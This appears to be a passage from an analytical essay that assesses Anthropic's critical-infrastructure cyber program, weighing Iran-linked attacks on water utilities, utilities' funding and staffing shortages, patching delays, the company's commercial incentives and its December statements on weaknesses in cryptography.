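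On November 30, Unit 42, the research team of CIDP partner Palo Alto Networks, published a study of CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group had spent 18 months preparing to tamper with controllers from several manufacturers. In 2023 it had put slogans on operators' screens, but now it was copying the files that describe how a plant works, rewriting the controllers' programs and faking the values that operators see. It used the manufacturers' own engineering software, so its commands looked like an engineer's normal work. On December 4, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported that researchers had grown more concerned about a prolific attacker because it had expanded its capabilities.

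The evidence for state-sponsored attacks on infrastructure is therefore strong. If anything, Anthropic's description understates what Iran is doing, since its hackers are already causing disruption. But these hackers didn't need years to gain a foothold because, as ThreatRoundup notes, they could reach the controllers directly from the internet.

### Shortages of money, staff and government help

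Lee estimated that companies spend about 95% of their security budgets on office systems and 5% on operational technology (OT). At that split, if the water utility spent $200,000 a year on security, $10,000 would protect the equipment that moves the water. Lee called the estimate anecdotal, and his company would benefit if the 5% grew. The estimate also doesn't account for the size of the budgets, which is the bigger problem for small utilities.

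Tatyana Bolton, who heads the OT Cyber Coalition, told the same hearing that about 1,500 of the 3,144 US counties are rural and lack the resources to protect themselves. Outside money helped in Littleton, where a grant paid for the equipment that helped reveal the intruders. The TXOne Networks survey on obstacles to patching also supports Anthropic's claim, though much of the evidence for it comes from companies that sell OT security. Still, nobody in the debate seems to argue that small utilities have enough security staff.

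Utilities have also lost some of the federal help they relied on. CISA normally coordinates between technology companies and infrastructure operators. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the Trump administration had slashed the agency's funding, staff and resources and proposed further cuts. The nominee to run the agency had been waiting on the Senate for more than a year. Axios gave no figures for the cuts, so its article doesn't show how much of the agency's work they affected.

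Private companies would find some of that work hard to replace. Lee described how Dragos and the National Security Agency analyzed PIPEDREAM, malware that could attack many kinds of industrial equipment, before anyone used it. CISA and an electricity industry group were then able to warn operators because they knew who the operators were and how to reach them. A CIDP partner can learn what to look for from Anthropic's threat research, but a utility that isn't a customer of any partner may never hear about it.

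Even large operators have lost confidence in the government. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy were among the companies that launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February to improve coordination and prepare for a major crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). These companies can pay for good security, but they lack someone to organize the response when an attack affects several industries at once, and the CIDP doesn't offer that.

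The CIDP's partners, which include Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, are also well funded. The program will ease the shortage only if they pass the benefit on to utilities that couldn't otherwise afford their help.

Lee also doubted that better technology was operators' greatest need. He said they already had the tools to stop the vast majority of threats, and cited a SANS Institute analysis that identified five especially effective security measures. But many operators had not put such measures in place. The water utility might get more from spending $10,000 on a properly configured firewall, which Claude could help set up, than on a search for unknown flaws.

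### Finding flaws and fixing them

The best-supported premise is that repairs have fallen behind discovery. According to IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, at Google's Project Zero. For most of 2025, such discoveries still numbered in the single or double digits. Opus 4.6 then found hundreds, and Mythos found thousands. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that outside experts also consider repair the bottleneck.

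Fixes can take far longer in infrastructure, and this was true long before AI models could find flaws. Zetter described a weakness in the radio link between the front and rear of American trains. The devices barely check who is sending a command, so someone with cheap radio equipment could order a train to brake. The researcher Neil Smith found the problem in 2012 and, together with a government security team, tried to persuade the Association of American Railroads to fix it. The association called the danger theoretical. It announced a replacement only in 2025, after Smith and CISA threatened to publish the details, and the replacement won't begin before 2027. The repair will therefore come at least 15 years after the discovery, and a better model in 2012 would not have shortened most of that delay.

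If repairs are the bottleneck, Anthropic has a good reason to help with them, but it could get faster results almost anywhere outside critical infrastructure. Mozilla kept up with fixing the flaws that Mythos Preview helped find in Firefox, while a water utility may have to wait months to install one patch. The reason to start with infrastructure must be the size of the possible harm. Bolton cited a 2023 estimate that losing water service across the United States for one day would cost $43.5 billion in sales. An outage that large is very unlikely, but even a local one can leave a hospital without water.

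The success with Firefox also supports the premise that models can help repair weaknesses before attackers use them. But the evidence so far comes from ordinary software maintained by capable staff. Neither Anthropic nor its partners have published a comparable result for industrial equipment, and in many of the 2026 attacks it was already too late to repair the weaknesses before attackers used them.

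### Whether repairs would stop these attacks

Both parts of the Mission center on finding and fixing vulnerabilities. But Anthropic stresses in its threat reports that attackers use AI at every stage of an attack, and many of the attackers it describes got in without exploiting a software flaw. The table compares some of the best-documented cases.

| Attack | What the attackers relied on | Would a patch have stopped them? | Part of the Mission that could help |
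|---|---|---|---|
| Iran-linked attacks on US utilities | controllers open to the internet | mostly not | partners who find exposed controllers and isolate them |
| Volt Typhoon in Littleton | access they already had | not once they were inside | partners who monitor industrial networks |
| Monterrey water utility | guessing the password of a control interface | no | trial break-ins that expose weak passwords |
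| ShinyHunters data thefts | stolen passwords and access keys | mostly not | threat research on the group's methods |
| Chinese-speaking group's work on network equipment | previously unknown flaws | yes, if the manufacturer had found them first | searches for flaws, including OSS Scanner |

Patches would clearly have helped in only one of the five cases. The cases are not a random sample, and they probably understate the importance of unknown flaws, because victims may never discover that an attacker used one. But finding more flaws in code was not the most urgent task in defending utilities against the attacks they faced in 2026.

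The CIDP is better suited to countering these attacks than its focus on vulnerabilities suggests. Three of its founding partners specialize in OT security, and Nozomi Networks sells products that identify the equipment on an industrial network and detect threats to it. Such a product could detect a change to a pump controller's program at three in the morning, even if the commands came from genuine engineering software. The threat research could help partners recognize particular attackers. Anthropic's separate offer to states and large operators covers responding to break-ins and staging trial attacks as well as repairs.

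The fit also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. A controller that anyone on the internet can reach may have no flaw in its code, but a sensible security company would still want to fix the exposure. Anthropic hopes to repair "weaknesses", a word broad enough to include exposed controllers and shared passwords. The program could address most of the cases in the table if partners interpret it this broadly, but it will miss most of them if partners mainly search code.

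Anthropic based the announcement more on Project Glasswing than on the threat reports. It names no attacker or victim when it explains the danger of misuse and footholds, and it draws on Glasswing to argue that finding vulnerabilities has not reduced the risk enough. The threat reports may have influenced the decision to include threat research in the CIDP, but Anthropic's own cases would have supported putting more emphasis on stolen passwords and monitoring than on flaws in code.

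### What AI cannot fix

Anthropic is right to admit that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix." For example, a model can't pay for a spare pump or decide that a city can go without water for an afternoon, and it couldn't have made the railroads replace their radio devices. Zetter pointed out that researchers who began studying industrial systems after Stuxnet found basic design problems that no patch could solve.

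Chris Grove of Nozomi Networks told Axios in April that AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. It may help attackers more where patches have to wait for a shutdown. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to write an exploit for a water utility's pump controllers, while the utility needs two weeks to analyze the patch and then has to wait another 20 weeks for a planned shutdown to install it. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day and the utility's analysis to two days, the attacker's total time falls by 90% and the utility's by about 8%.

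AI helps the utility much more with work that doesn't have to wait for a shutdown, such as isolating the controllers or monitoring the network. Better design could eventually remove some weaknesses. Johnson lists new security architectures and coding standards among Anthropic's long-term goals, along with automating most triage and patching. New designs would help future controllers more than those already in the pump houses.

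The admission makes Anthropic's announcement more believable, since the company could easily have promised more. But Anthropic has set no public target for the CIDP. Unless it says which problems it expects AI to solve, it could blame almost any disappointing result on problems AI can't solve.

### Selling protection against a danger it adds to

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic sells protection against a danger that its own products increase. In a draft blog post that it accidentally made public in March, before Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it signaled a coming wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Chmura (2026) argued in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Mythos would probably increase the risk by shortening the time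 between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. Attackers have also used Anthropic's less capable models, which anyone can buy.

Anthropic uses the same danger to promote its products. On a product page titled *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, it warns that advanced hacking skills will be widely accessible within months and that defenders must act urgently, which gives a security manager who believes it a good reason to pay for Claude.

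The Cyber Mission could bring in business even if Anthropic provides part of it for free. Utilities and governments that start with credits may later become paying customers, and security companies that build Claude into their products will need to keep buying access. Some founding partners already have other business with Anthropic. Constantin notes that Hitachi signed a strategic partnership with the company in May. In September, Anthropic announced on its *Partnerships* page a project with Accenture on independent evaluation of advanced AI, in which both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture will therefore help evaluate AI models while working with Anthropic to bring them to infrastructure companies.

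The Mission's timing was also useful to Anthropic, because a company about to sell shares benefits from looking responsible and essential to national security. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 18 days after it launched the Mission, according to an October report in Fortune. The listing can't explain the whole effort, because Anthropic was already working with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on a model water plant in 2025, but it may have influenced when and how prominently the company announced the Mission.

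A utility with a well-protected pump is safer whether or not Anthropic profits. The company's commercial interest is more likely to distort its choice of problems than to make its help useless. Anthropic earns money when customers run its models, so it has a reason to prefer work that needs a lot of computing, such as scanning code, over cheap measures such as taking a controller off the internet. The partners also have their own products to sell, and nobody in the program represents the utilities.

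Constantin reported that Anthropic also caps its liability for OSS Scanner at $1,000. The cap is understandable for a free service, but it leaves maintainers with most of the risk of acting on a mistake.

Anthropic's best reply is that other developers would soon create the same danger anyway. In the spring, CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* relayed reports that OpenAI was about six months behind in building a comparable model. GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos on one of the UK government's tests. If security skills come largely from general programming skill, no developer can easily improve one without the other. A leading developer can at least give defenders early access. Anthropic hopes this will eventually lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders".

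This is a good argument for the Cyber Mission, assuming that models like Mythos will exist in any case. It is a weaker defense of how quickly Anthropic develops and sells them, because a leading company can push its competitors to move faster. It also doesn't settle who should pay to protect utilities that can't afford to protect themselves. If Anthropic earns money from models that make attacks cheaper, there is a reasonable case that it should cover more of that cost. On the day it launched the Cyber Mission, the company committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. Anthropic has not announced an amount for the CIDP.

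The Iranian attacks complicate both sides of this dispute. Many of the controllers would have been just as exposed if Anthropic had never existed, so the company is not merely selling a remedy for risks its own products create. But the attacks also show that utilities urgently need help with problems that don't require Anthropic's most powerful model.

### The December statements on cryptography

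Two months after the launch, Anthropic disclosed another danger its models had helped reveal. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

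They recommend moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The US standards for it rely on different mathematics and don't share the newly found weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

This was the second such statement in a week. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), published on December 2, came from eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It supported the US government's call for a faster transition but did not mention the companies' own discoveries. Neither statement mentions the Cyber Mission, so there is no basis for counting the cryptography work as part of it.

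The reasoning is similar, however. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that stopping legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. This is a responsible way to handle such a discovery, but it prevents most outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are.

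The transition may be especially slow for infrastructure operators. If the water utility's controllers accept only firmware with the manufacturer's digital signature, they rely on cryptography to reject forgeries. The two companies have not named the affected methods, so the utility can't tell whether its controllers use one of them. If they do, the manufacturer would have to supply firmware that checks signatures differently, or new controllers if the old ones can't run it, and the utility would need another shutdown to install either.
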